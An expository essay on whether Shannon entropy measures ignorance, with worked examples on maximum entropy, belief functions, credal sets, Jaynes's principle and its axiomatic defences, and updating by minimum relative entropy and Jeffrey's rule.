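# Entropy as a measure of ignorance: how maximum-entropy and Bayesian reasoning treat unassigned probability

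## What do probability and entropy each measure?

Probability theory assigns a number to each possible answer to a question. Information theory combines these numbers into one, called entropy, which is larger when the answer is harder to guess. Physicists, statisticians and AI researchers use both to reason from incomplete information, and some of them call entropy a measure of ignorance. Others object that this confuses ignorance with chance. A person may be unable to predict a coin toss because the coin is fair or because they know nothing about it, and the entropy can be the same in both cases.

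### Probabilities on a frame

A frame is a list of outcomes, exactly one of which must be true. A probability distribution over the frame assigns each outcome a non-negative number, and these numbers add up to 1. The probability of a set of outcomes is the sum of its members' probabilities. A fair die has a frame of six outcomes, each with probability 1/6, so the probability of rolling an even number is 1/2.

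People have long disagreed about what probabilities mean. Caticha (2008), in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, describes the two main interpretations. For a frequentist, the probability of an outcome is the share of a large number of identical trials in which it occurs. For a Bayesian, it is a degree of belief, so it also applies to questions with no trials to count, such as whether there is life on Mars. Ignorance is a harder problem for Bayesians, because they must assign a probability even when there are no trials to base it on. Caticha points out that the rules of probability only derive new probabilities from ones already assigned, and don't determine how to assign the elementary ones.

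One of those rules is conditioning, the Bayesian way to learn that an event has happened: rule out the outcomes that the event excludes and rescale the rest so that they again add up to 1. In symbols, P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero. If someone rolls a die and reports an even number, then 1, 3 and 5 drop to zero, while 2, 4 and 6 each go from 1/6 to (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. The surviving outcomes keep their old ratios to one another. (This is harmless for a die. It matters more when nobody had any evidence for the old ratios.)

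### From counting to entropy

Ralph Hartley, an engineer at Bell Labs, proposed a measure of information in *Transmission of Information* (1928), and wanted to base it on "physical as contrasted with psychological considerations". He ignored the meaning of a telegram and counted the different messages the sender could have chosen. With a key that has three positions, two presses allow 3 × 3 = 9 messages and three presses allow 27. Each press multiplies the number of messages by three but adds the same amount of work for the sender, so Hartley took the logarithm, which also grows by a fixed amount with each press. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a choice among n alternatives carries log2(n) bits. One press of the key carries log2(3) = 1.585 bits, and two presses carry log2(9) = 3.17, twice as much. A roll of a die carries log2(6) = 2.585 bits. A report that the number is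 even leaves three possible outcomes, and a choice among three carries 1.585 bits, so the report provides one bit.

Hartley's measure takes account only of the length of the list. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, extended it in 1948 to outcomes with unequal probabilities. An outcome with probability p has a "surprise" of log2(1/p): 1 bit at p = 0.5, 2 bits at p = 0.25. Shannon entropy is the average surprise,

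H = sum over outcomes of p × log2(1/p).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits. If all n outcomes are equally likely, the formula reduces to Hartley's log2(n), the maximum for any distribution over n outcomes.

Caticha presents Shannon's argument for this formula as three requirements on a measure of missing information. The measure must vary continuously with the probabilities and depend on nothing else. When the probabilities are equal, it must grow with the number of outcomes. It must also give the same total whether someone finds the answer in one step or in two, which is called the grouping property. For example, choosing one of six equal outcomes can be split into choosing one of two groups and then one of the three members of that group, so the measure for six must equal the measure for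 two plus the measure for three. The logarithm, up to a choice of unit, is the only increasing function that satisfies this for all whole numbers. The measure for unequal probabilities follows from grouping equal ones. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, for instance, correspond to groups of three, two and one out of six equal outcomes. The entropy of choosing a group is the entropy of all six outcomes, 2.585 bits, minus the average entropy left within the groups, 1/2 × 1.585 + 1/3 × 1 bits. That leaves 1.46 bits, the same value that the formula for H gives.

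It is tempting to read entropy as a gauge of how much evidence someone has. It isn't one. Suppose a detective puts 0.9 on one suspect and 0.05 on each of two others, an entropy of 0.57 bits. If the main suspect turns out to be innocent, conditioning leaves 0.5 on each of the other two, and the entropy rises to 1 bit. The detective knows more than before and is less able to name the killer. (On average, over everything the detective might learn from a piece of evidence, entropy does not rise. In a single case it can.)

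Relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares two distributions over the same frame. The relative entropy of p with respect to q is the sum over outcomes of p × log2(p/q). It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For p = (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and q = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) it is 0.085 bits. Swapping p and q gives 0.082 bits, so relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and one has to say which distribution is the starting point. The 0.085 is also log2(3) minus the Shannon entropy of p, or 1.585 − 1.5. In general, for any p over n outcomes, the relative entropy with respect to the uniform distribution, which gives every outcome the same probability, is log2(n) minus the Shannon entropy of p. Shannon entropy therefore amounts to a comparison with the uniform distribution. Caticha notes that the uniform distribution ends up as "the standard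 of complete ignorance" even though the requirements mention no reference distribution. Much of the later dispute is over whether it should have that role.

### The three assassins

A murder story by Philippe Smets, a Belgian researcher who worked on alternatives to ordinary probability, shows the difficulty with only three suspects. *Probabilistic Belief Change* (Voorbraak, 2013) retells it. One of three assassins, Peter, Paul or Mary, has killed Mr. Jones on the orders of Big Boss. Big Boss tossed a fair coin to decide whether the killer would be a man (heads) or a woman (tails). Nobody has any information on how Big Boss chose between Peter and Paul if the coin landed heads.

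The evidence sets Mary's probability at 0.5 and the two men's combined probability at 0.5. It does not determine how to divide the men's 0.5 between them, and there are several ways to treat this undivided probability.

The obvious choice is to split the men's probability evenly, giving 0.25 for Peter, 0.25 for Paul and 0.5 for Mary. The entropy is 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits. Voorbraak ascribes this answer to "strict Bayesians", who pick it as the least informative distribution that fits the story. Maximum entropy, the rule that selects the distribution with the highest Shannon entropy among those that satisfy the known conditions, gives the same answer, since any uneven split has lower entropy (0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 give 1.36 bits). By the grouping property, the 1.5 bits divide into two parts. The choice between a man and a woman contributes 1 bit, which rests on a coin toss that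 really happened. The choice between Peter and Paul contributes half a bit, because it is worth 1 bit but arises only half the time, and this half bit rests only on the decision to split evenly. If Big Boss had tossed a second fair coin to choose between the men, and everyone had known it, the distribution and its entropy would be the same.

Dempster-Shafer theory, also known as the theory of belief functions, can leave the 0.5 for Peter and Paul undivided. It assigns "mass" to sets of outcomes as well as to single outcomes, so {Peter, Paul} gets 0.5, Mary gets 0.5, and neither man gets any mass of his own. Because this mass function is not a probability distribution over the three names, Shannon's formula does not apply directly to them, and researchers have built other measures for uncommitted mass.

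One can also keep every split between Peter and Paul as possible. The state of belief is then a credal set, the set of all distributions that give Peter x, Paul 0.5 − x and Mary 0.5, with x anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Their entropies range from 1 bit, when either man has probability 0, to 1.5 bits at the even split. For now, the credal set and the mass function give the same bounds for every event. For example, both put Peter's probability between 0 and 0.5. If Peter turns out to have an alibi, whether the bounds still match depends on the rule for updating the set.

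So far the killer has had to be one of the three, but Big Boss might also employ someone the police have never heard of. The standard remedy is to add a dummy outcome such as "all other possibilities". Dubois and Prade (2013) discuss this in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* and find an even split "not very convincing in that case". An even split over four entries puts 0.25 on a single entry that stands for everybody else in the world. One could reserve a smaller amount, say 0.1, and let the coin divide the remainder, which leaves 0.45 for Mary and 0.45 for the two men together, but nothing in the story supports 0.1 over 0.01 or 0.3.

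| Treatment | Peter | Paul | Peter or Paul, undivided | Mary | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.25 | 0.25 | none | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mass on the pair | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Every split | 0 to 0.5 | the rest of the men's 0.5 | none | 0.5 | 0 |
| Open list, 0.1 reserved | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

### Outcome uncertainty and ignorance

This story involves both outcome uncertainty, which is how evenly a probability distribution is spread over the frame, and ignorance, which is how far the evidence fails to fix the probabilities themselves. The choice between a man and a woman has the greatest possible outcome uncertainty but no ignorance, because the evidence fixes the two probabilities as equal. For the choice between Peter and Paul, the evidence doesn't fix the probabilities at all, so any figure for the outcome uncertainty depends on how one handles that ignorance.

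Dubois and Prade use a coin to distinguish ignorance from uncertainty about an outcome. One person has never tested the coin and knows nothing of its mechanical properties. Another has tossed it a million times and seen equal numbers of heads and tails. Both are equally uncertain about the next toss, and if both assign 0.5 to heads, both distributions have an entropy of 1 bit. But the first person has no evidence about the coin and can hope to predict better after a few tosses, whereas the second has nearly as much evidence as one could have, so more tosses will hardly help. In their account, ignorance implies uncertainty about the outcome, but uncertainty does not imply ignorance.

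The gap is wider for a third coin that has either two heads or two tails, when nobody knows which. Under each hypothesis the outcome is certain, so the entropy is zero and chance plays no part. Someone who spreads belief evenly over the two hypotheses still assigns heads a probability of 0.5, which gives an entropy of 1 bit.

No measure that meets Shannon's first requirement can distinguish these three coins, because such a measure depends on the probabilities "and on nothing else", as Caticha puts it. Equal probabilities must get equal scores, whatever anyone knew when assigning them. Caticha doesn't present this as a defect, and it may not be one when the aim is to measure how much more information it would take to identify the true outcome, given the probabilities.

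Inconsistent vocabulary makes this harder to follow. Caticha calls Shannon entropy a measure "of ignorance or of missing information", using "ignorance" to mean uncertainty about the outcome. Machine learning usually distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) treats Shannon entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. It assigns zero epistemic uncertainty to an agent that holds a single distribution, because such an agent "pretends to have precise knowledge". By that account, the even split over the assassins has 1.5 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. That would be right if the Big Boss had tossed two coins, but it is wrong for the Big Boss in the story.

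*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the criticism that a uniform distribution cannot distinguish precise knowledge that a coin is fair from complete ignorance about the coin. A more refined measure is mutual information, the average drop in entropy that an agent with beliefs spread over several candidate distributions would expect from learning which one is true. Many researchers use it to measure epistemic uncertainty, but *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that it measures how far the candidates diverge from one another, which is not the same as ignorance. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) adds another definition, using "pure uncertainty" only for cases where the upper and lower bounds on every event's probability are equal. It would allow Bayesian inference only where the gap between the bounds is small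 enough for the risk at stake.

In Voorbraak's usage, the clearest of these, a single probability distribution represents only uncertainty. A plain list of accepted statements, such as "the killer is Peter or Paul", represents only ignorance, because it rules outcomes in or out without weighing them. A set of distributions can represent both.

Someone who prefers a single distribution can reply that a distribution over every possible bias of the coin records the difference between the two people. They agree on the probability that the next toss lands heads, but they would respond differently to the result. If the person who never tested the coin spreads belief evenly over the biases, one toss that lands heads moves the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. For the person with a million tosses on record, the same toss moves it from 0.5 to about 0.5000005. This second-order distribution is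 still an ordinary probability distribution. The critic will ask where the even spread over biases came from, since the person who never tested the coin had no more evidence for it than for the original 0.5.

Defenders of maximum entropy, Bayesian conditioning, belief functions and sets of probabilities disagree about whether one number, or one distribution, can represent both outcome uncertainty and ignorance. They also disagree about whether, if it cannot, someone who has to reason or act on that number or distribution loses anything.

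## How does maximum entropy assign the probability that evidence leaves open?

In 1957 the American physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed maximum entropy as a general rule for assigning the probabilities that evidence leaves open. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* traces the idea to his view that entropy in physics and entropy in communication are the same concept. Physicists had long used an entropy formula for heat and gases, and Shannon had arrived at the same formula for messages. On this view, statistical mechanics, which predicts the bulk behaviour of matter from averages over its particles, is a case of reasoning from incomplete information.

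Jaynes's argument for maximizing entropy depends on reading entropy as a measure of missing information. Anyone who picks a distribution with less entropy than the evidence allows acts as if they had information they lack, and Jaynes thought that such a choice would be an arbitrary assumption. Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, quotes his claim that the maximum-entropy distribution is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

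### A die with a mean of 5

Suppose we know only that a six-sided die has a mean score of 5. (People dispute whether the average of actual rolls can serve as such a constraint.) A fair die has a mean of 3.5, so this one must favour the high faces, but many distributions have a mean of 5. The die could land on 5 every time, giving an entropy of zero; on 6 four times in five and on 1 otherwise, giving 0.72 bits; or on 4 and 6 equally often, giving 1 bit.

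Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under conditions, give the distribution with the most entropy. Each condition gets its own multiplier, here λ0 for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 and λ1 for the mean. With natural logarithms, which change only the unit, the quantity to maximize is

Q = −Σ p_i ln p_i + λ0 (1 − Σ p_i) + λ1 (5 − Σ i p_i).

Both brackets are zero whenever the conditions hold, so for every permitted distribution Q is just the entropy. At the maximum the derivative with respect to each probability p_j must be zero:

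−ln p_j − 1 − λ0 − λ1 j = 0, and therefore p_j = e^(−1−λ0) × e^(−λ1 j).

The first factor is the same for every face and makes the probabilities sum to 1. The second multiplies the probability by a fixed ratio, r = e^(−λ1), from each face to the next. So p_j = r^j / (r + r² + … + r⁶), and r is the only unknown. The die is fair when r = 1. The mean rises with r and reaches 5 at r = 1.877. *Maximum entropy coin toss, revisited* (2022) solves the equation for this die by computer. Rounded, the probabilities for faces 1 to 6 are 0.021, 0.039, 0.072, 0.136, 0.255 and 0.478.

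The maximum-entropy probabilities for a die with a mean roll of 5 have an entropy of about 1.97 bits, against 2.58 for a fair die, so learning the mean provided 0.61 bits of information. An even spread over 4, 5 and 6 also has a mean of 5, but its entropy is only 1.58 bits. In Jaynes's terms, someone who chose it would be assuming a further 0.39 bits of information that the evidence doesn't supply.

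The same steps work for other constraints. Nuclear TALENT's *Assigning probabilities (II)*, a physics course text, applies them to continuous quantities. A positive quantity with a known mean gets the exponential distribution, and a quantity with a known mean and variance gets the normal distribution, or bell curve. Much of the rule's appeal to scientists is that it produces distributions they already used.

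### Two traits and no stated link

In 1984 Gull and Skilling posed a problem about kangaroos, which BenZvi retells for physics students in *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*. If a third of kangaroos are left-handed and a third drink Foster's, what proportion do both? The Nuclear TALENT version assumes instead that 70 per cent of people in Scandinavia are blonde and 10 per cent are left-handed.

Let x be the proportion of people who are both. Then 0.7 − x are blonde and right-handed, 0.1 − x are left-handed and not blonde, and the remaining 0.2 + x are neither. The evidence allows any x from 0 to 0.1. With one unknown there is no need for multipliers, and setting the derivative of the entropy to zero gives

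x (0.2 + x) = (0.7 − x)(0.1 − x).

The x² terms cancel and x = 0.07, or 7 per cent. That is 0.7 × 0.1, the answer for two independent traits, although nobody had said that the traits were independent. The algebra gives the product for any pair of percentages, so the answer for the kangaroos is one in nine.

The Nuclear TALENT course text defends x = 0.07 by arguing that any other value implies a correlation that is not in the evidence. Below 0.07, left-handed people are less likely than others to be blonde, and above it they are more likely. The text then maximizes three other functions in place of the Shannon entropy, and none gives 0.07. The sum of the logarithms of the probabilities gives 0.053, a function built on square roots gives 0.066, and one that weights each logarithm by the squared probability gives 0.100, which would make every left-handed Scandinavian blonde.

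### An answer with no remainder

In the Scandinavian example, maximum entropy assigns probabilities of 0.07, 0.63, 0.03 and 0.27. These add up to 1, so no probability remains unassigned to reflect what the evidence left open. The totals of 0.7 and 0.1 came from evidence and the overlap of 0.07 came from the rule, but a reader who sees only the finished distribution cannot tell. As with the even split between Peter and Paul, the numbers would be the same if someone had measured the overlap and found it to be 0.07.

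With the die the gap between evidence and answer is wider. The ranges below follow from the mean alone.

| Face | Probabilities compatible with a mean of 5 | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.333 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 0.255 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.478 |

A mean of 5 doesn't establish that the die can land on 6, since it might land on 5 every time. Maximum entropy still assigns 6 a precise probability, which is nearly one half.

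The distribution also does not show how good the constraints were. Dimitrov (2019), in *The Art of Probability Assignment*, quotes Jaynes as accepting a constraint even if it might be "only the guess of an idiot". Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, likewise counts false information as information, provided the reasoner accepts it as true. One can keep the list of constraints with the distribution, but then the list, not the distribution, records what the evidence fixed.

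So why accept numbers that the evidence didn't supply? Defenders of the rule have given several quite different answers.

### Counting arrangements

Nuclear TALENT imagines monkeys throwing N balls at random into equal boxes, one box for each outcome. After each round, the fraction of balls in each box gives a candidate distribution. Throw away every candidate that breaks the constraints, and keep the one that turns up most often. The number of ways to get n1 balls in the first box, n2 in the second and so on is

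W = N! / (n1! × n2! × …).

For large n, ln n! is close to n ln n − n, and substituting this gives ln W ≈ N × H, where H is the candidate's entropy in natural units. The most frequent candidate is therefore the one with the highest entropy, and its lead grows very quickly with N. Suppose that 70 of 100 Scandinavians are blonde and 10 are left-handed. There are about 44 times as many ways to arrange the traits if seven people have both than if three do. Among 1,000 Scandinavians with the same proportions, arrangements in which 70 people have both traits outnumber those in which 30 do by about 4 × 10^16 to one.

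These numbers depend on treating every arrangement as equally likely. This is the uniform distribution assumption again, applied to arrangements instead of outcomes. If blonde hair and left-handedness had a common genetic cause, the real population would be one of the rare arrangements, and counting arrangements would not reveal this.

Grove, Halpern and Koller (1994), in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, turned the counting argument into a general method for computing degrees of belief. The method considers every possible world, meaning every way of distributing the properties of interest among N individuals. It treats all worlds as equally likely, discards those that conflict with what is known, and finds the fraction of the rest in which a statement is true. The degree of belief is the value that this fraction approaches as N grows. In their example, everyone with hepatitis has jaundice,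 about 80 per cent of jaundiced patients have hepatitis, about 25 per cent of patients have blue eyes, and Eric is a child with jaundice. The method gives 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis, 0.25 that he has blue eyes, and 0.2 for both, so it treats the two as independent. It ignores the fact that Eric is a child because none of the statistics mention children.

As N grows, worlds with high entropy vastly outnumber the rest, so a maximum-entropy calculation gives the same degrees of belief as counting worlds, without listing them. Grove and colleagues could establish this only for properties of single individuals, such as having jaundice. Once the knowledge includes relations between individuals, such as who infected whom, the link seems to disappear. Counting worlds still makes sense in those cases, but they suspect that maximum entropy has no role. This is awkward for anyone who justifies maximum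 entropy by counting worlds, since the justification seems to fail when people's properties depend on one another.

### Axioms, and Uffink's objection

Shore and Johnson took a different route in 1980. They set conditions on the method of inference itself, without assuming that entropy measures information. The conditions amount to a demand that different ways of using the same evidence should lead to the same result. Jizba and Korbel (2019), in *Comment on "Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data"*, list them in a form for discrete outcomes:

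- Uniqueness: the method gives one answer.
- Permutation invariance: relabelling the outcomes makes no difference.
- Subset independence: it makes no difference whether one handles separate groups of outcomes through their own conditional distributions or all at once. If the only news about a die is that 6 has probability 0.4, the other five faces stay equal to one another, at 0.12 each.
- System independence: given independent constraints on independent systems, it makes no difference whether one treats the systems separately or together.

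(A fifth condition, that the answer should be uniform when there is no information, appears in later versions.)

The logarithm comes from system independence. Subset independence already means that the quantity to maximize is a sum over outcomes of some function F(p). For two systems, each with its own constraints, the multiplier method shows that the derivative of F at any pair of outcomes equals a term for the first system plus a term for the second. If the joint probabilities have to be products, then the derivative of F must turn products into sums. Logarithms are the only continuous functions that do that, which leads back to −p ln p. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, reports similar uniqueness results from others and argues that, in a rather narrow setting, a single common-sense principle is enough.

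Jos Uffink, a Dutch philosopher of physics, was not convinced. In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995) he argued that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions, and that a whole family of rules meets the reasonable part of the conditions. These rules maximize the Rényi entropies,

R = log2(Σ p^α) / (1 − α),

where the order α is a positive number other than 1. As α approaches 1, R approaches Shannon entropy.

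The disagreement is about when system independence applies. On the weaker reading, it applies only when we know that two systems are independent. We then search only among product distributions, for which the Rényi entropy of the pair is the sum of the two separate Rényi entropies. Maximizing the sum maximizes each part, so treating the systems jointly or separately gives the same answer for every α. On the stronger reading, the answer must be a product whenever the evidence contains no information about a connection between the systems, and of these rules only maximizing Shannon entropy meets that requirement.

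The choice of α matters a good deal in practice. Maximizing the Rényi entropy of order 2 minimizes the sum of squared probabilities. For the die with a mean of 5, this gives faces 1 to 6 probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which rules out faces 1 and 2 although the evidence does not. For the Scandinavians, it gives an overlap of 10 per cent. Adding independence as a constraint brings the overlap back to 7 per cent. Someone who finds these answers absurd probably holds the stronger reading without realizing it.

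Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, accept the weaker reading but still try to recover Shannon's formula. For identical systems, the condition leaves a family of entropies with one free parameter, η, where η = 0 gives the logarithmic entropy and η = 1 corresponds to order 2. They argue that η can't depend on the person, because two people with the same starting beliefs and the same information should reach the same conclusion. It can't depend on the system either. Suppose two independent systems, one on Earth and the other in a distant galaxy, each had their own η. A joint treatment has to use a single value, and it agrees with the separate treatments only if that value equals both. So η must be the same for everything, and experiment has to determine its value. The success of statistical mechanics for every system at or near thermal equilibrium fixes it at 0.

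This is a weaker claim than Shore and Johnson's, because it relies on physics where theirs was supposed to rely on logic. It also needs the premise that one entropy should serve for all inference, and a critic who denies that premise can reject the claim. Even if the premise is granted, some further argument is needed to get from the behaviour of gases to inferences about the hair of Scandinavians.

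*Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) argues that the stronger reading is the weak point of the Shore and Johnson argument, since real systems are often strongly correlated. It recommends a generalized family of entropies for such cases, with applications in economics and ecology. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) adds the axiom that nobody should be able to infer an entropy's parameter from a uniform distribution. When this axiom is applied to two generalized families, only Rényi entropy remains. Dimitrov calls the Rényi entropies "equally reasonable" and thinks the problem is Jaynes's phrase "least committed", which in his view people readily accept until someone has to define it.

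### Independence by design

Caticha had earlier presented the independence condition as a matter of consistency, but in his 2021 paper he stresses that it "is not a consistency requirement". Under that paper's version, if prior beliefs treat two systems as independent and new information concerns only one of them, the updated beliefs should still treat them as independent. The condition is a choice in the design of a tool, and it follows from a policy of changing beliefs only as far as new information requires. He defends the policy on practical grounds: science would be impossible if nobody could study one part of the world without first understanding all the rest. He accepts the risk that the systems may turn out to be correlated. On this account, Rényi's and similar entropies fail as updating tools because they introduce correlations that neither the prior beliefs nor the constraints contain.

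That seems to be the most defensible form of the axiomatic case, because it explicitly treats independence as a default. It also gives up the interpretation of entropy that Jaynes started from. Caticha writes that entropy "needs no interpretation", whether as uncertainty or as an amount of information, and that one only has to know how to use it.

Caticha also criticizes the standard rule for selecting one distribution and rejecting the rest. In his version, every distribution that satisfies the constraints is kept, with a weight proportional to the exponential of its entropy and to a factor for how densely distinguishable distributions lie in that region. For a single Scandinavian, the preference for higher entropy is mild. The exponential weight for an overlap of zero is 87 per cent of the weight for 7 per cent. The enormous ratios in the monkey argument come from multiplying the entropy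 by the number of people. Even so, averaging the candidates with these weights produces a single distribution, which no longer shows the spread among them.

### Objective Bayesianism

Williamson defends the rule as part of a view of rational belief. On this view, degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability (the Structural norm) and fit the evidence, including any known frequencies (the Evidential norm). Beyond that, they should be as even as possible between the basic outcomes (the Equivocation norm), which he makes precise using maximum entropy. He supports this choice with an argument about worst-case expected losses, and takes the list of basic outcomes from the language in which the person reasons.

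Williamson's version of maximum entropy relies on empirical probabilities that exist in the world, an idea Jaynes rejected. If someone knows only that a statement's empirical probability lies in a range, the rule picks the value in the range closest to 0.5. *In Defense of Objective Bayesianism*, a forum post about Williamson's book of that name, gives the simplest cases. Someone with no evidence about a statement should believe it to degree 0.5, and someone with evidence that its probability is at least 0.8 should believe it to degree exactly 0.8. The post calls this "somewhat counter-intuitive". The evidence allows any value from 0.8 up, yet someone who knew that the probability was exactly 0.8 would hold the same belief.

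Williamson objects that keeping every distribution that fits the evidence leads to conclusions that are too weak. Often one can infer only that a probability lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Maximum entropy usually gives much more definite answers. In his example, an experiment has four possible outcomes, and the only evidence is that the first has probability 0.1. The other three share 0.9, so the evidence allows the second outcome any probability from 0 to 0.9. The Equivocation norm supplies the definite answer, 0.3.

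## What happens when a constraint is added, changed or withdrawn?

Maximum entropy assigns probabilities when the only information is a list of constraints. Usually people already hold a distribution when they get new information, and they need a rule for revising it. One such rule, minimum relative entropy, selects the distribution with the smallest relative entropy with respect to the old one, among those that satisfy the new constraint. If the old distribution is uniform, the result is the maximum-entropy distribution under the new constraint.

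Caticha derives the formula from two design criteria based on his policy of minimal change. One is the independence condition he uses against the Rényi entropies, and the other is much like Shore and Johnson's subset independence. As in their argument, only one formula satisfies both criteria, here the sum over outcomes of p log(p/q), where q is the old probability and p the new one.

### When the constraint makes an event certain

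Suppose the constraint gives some event B probability 1. Outcomes outside B drop to zero. For the rest, the multiplier method from the previous section, applied to Σ p_j ln(p_j/q_j) with a multiplier λ for the total, gives

ln(p_j/q_j) + 1 + λ = 0.

The ratio p_j/q_j is therefore the same for every outcome in B. Since the new probabilities must add up to 1, this ratio is one divided by the old probability of B, which is the rule for conditioning on B. Toda (2011), in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, derives Bayes' rule this way, from axioms under which a reasoner uses all the relevant evidence and otherwise changes the probabilities as little as possible.

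Updating on new information can break an earlier constraint. For a die with a mean of 5, the maximum-entropy probabilities of 2, 4 and 6 are 0.039, 0.136 and 0.478. If someone rolls it and reports an even number, these become about 0.06, 0.21 and 0.73, and the mean rises to 5.35, so the original constraint no longer holds. This is consistent because the mean of 5 described the die and the report describes one roll, but the updating rule itself doesn't distinguish between the two.

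### When the evidence is uncertain

Evidence often doesn't make anything certain. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, imagine a radio listener who knows that either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud is about to read Shakespeare. After hearing the voice, the listener thinks it was probably Olivier. To use conditioning, the listener would need to have assigned probabilities in advance to a list of vocal features, which nobody does when recognizing a voice.

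The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Divide the frame into groups that don't overlap and together cover it (a partition), decide on new probabilities for the groups, and leave the proportions within each group alone. In symbols,

new P(A) = sum over groups E of P(A given E) × new P(E).

Diaconis and Zabell give the example of a theft with four equally likely defendants, a, b, c and d, of whom only a and b are left-handed. Evidence then suggests, with probability 0.8, that the thief is left-handed. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.4 each to a and b and 0.1 each to c and d. If the probability were 1 instead of 0.8, the rule would reduce to conditioning.

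Minimum relative entropy gives the same answer, because relative entropy splits into two parts, much as Shannon entropy does under the grouping property. The first part is the relative entropy between the new and old group probabilities. The second is the average relative entropy within the groups, weighted by the new group probabilities. The constraint fixes the first part, and the second is zero when the proportions inside each group stay the same.

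Diaconis and Zabell show that the match does not depend on the logarithm, since Jeffrey's answer is also closest by two other common measures of distance, though on one of them it ties with others. The measures can disagree when there are two partitions. Take two yes-or-no questions with all four combinations at 1/4, and raise the probability of "yes" to 2/3 on each. Minimum relative entropy gives 4/9 for two yeses, 2/9 for each mixed answer and 1/9 for two noes. Minimizing the largest gap in the probability of any event gives 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12. Diaconis and Zabell conclude that claims for maximum entropy as the only correct way to revise probabilities call for "considerable caution".

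They call finding the closest distribution "mechanical updating" and hold that Jeffrey's rule is justified instead by a judgement that the evidence bears only on the groups. If the evidence of left-handedness had been a blurred photograph that looked more like a than b, that judgement would be false and the even split would be wrong. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) argues that it is a mistake even to treat Jeffrey's rule as a special case of minimizing relative entropy, because the rule's natural generalization, to evidence that sets only lower bounds on probabilities, need not minimize relative entropy. That seems right about what justifies the rule, though the two calculations still agree for a single partition.

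Jeffrey's form also covers a problem with constraints on averages. As Brewer (2026), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, points out, an expected value is a property of someone's distribution, so it would be unusual to know one. He takes 100 quantities, each with a flat prior from 0 to 100. This looks like modest knowledge, yet it implies that their average is within about 6 of 50 with roughly 95 per cent probability. One can correct this by choosing a whole distribution for the average. Minimum relative entropy then multiplies the prior by a function of the average alone, so combinations with the same average keep their old ratios to each other. That is Jeffrey's rule, with one group for each value of the average. (Constraints that fit neither pattern are more contentious, and the Friedman–Shimony theorem and the Judy Benjamin problem both concern them.)

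### A constraint that disappears

Voorbraak gives a small example of adding a second constraint after a first. It uses two abstract statements, which could be that it will rain tomorrow and that it will be windy. Each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 0.25. The first constraint sets the probability that it will be both rainy and windy to 0.5. By Jeffrey's rule, the other three combinations share the remaining 0.5 equally, at 1/6 each.

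A second constraint now sets the probability of rain at 0.5. Rain currently has a probability of 0.5 + 1/6 = 2/3, so the update multiplies the probabilities of the two rainy combinations by 3/4 and those of the two dry ones by 3/2. The probability of both rain and wind falls to 0.375, so the first constraint, which set it at 0.5, no longer holds, even though the two constraints are compatible.

In the reverse order, the rain constraint changes nothing, because the uniform distribution already gives rain a probability of 0.5. The other constraint then sets the probability of rain and wind together to 0.5, which raises the probability of rain to 2/3, so this time the rain constraint no longer holds. If both constraints must hold together, rain without wind has probability 0, and only the split between the two dry combinations remains open.

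| Constraints imposed | Rain and wind | Rain only | Wind only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rain and wind 0.5, then rain 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rain 0.5, then rain and wind 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Diaconis and Zabell point out that imposing two sets of group probabilities alternately, over and over, also converges to the joint answer, the minimum relative entropy solution for both. Here the probability of rain without wind falls from 0.125 after the first round to 0.083 after the second, 0.063 after the third and 0.023 after the tenth.

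The order of updates does not always matter. In the theft example, suppose a second piece of evidence gives a probability of 0.7 that the thief is a woman, and the women are a and c. Updating on handedness and then sex gives probabilities of 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06 for a, b, c and d, and the reverse order gives the same result. Diaconis and Zabell prove that the two orders agree exactly when each update, made alone from the starting distribution, leaves the other partition's probabilities unchanged. Handedness and sex meet this condition because they were independent at the start, unlike rain and "both rain and wind".

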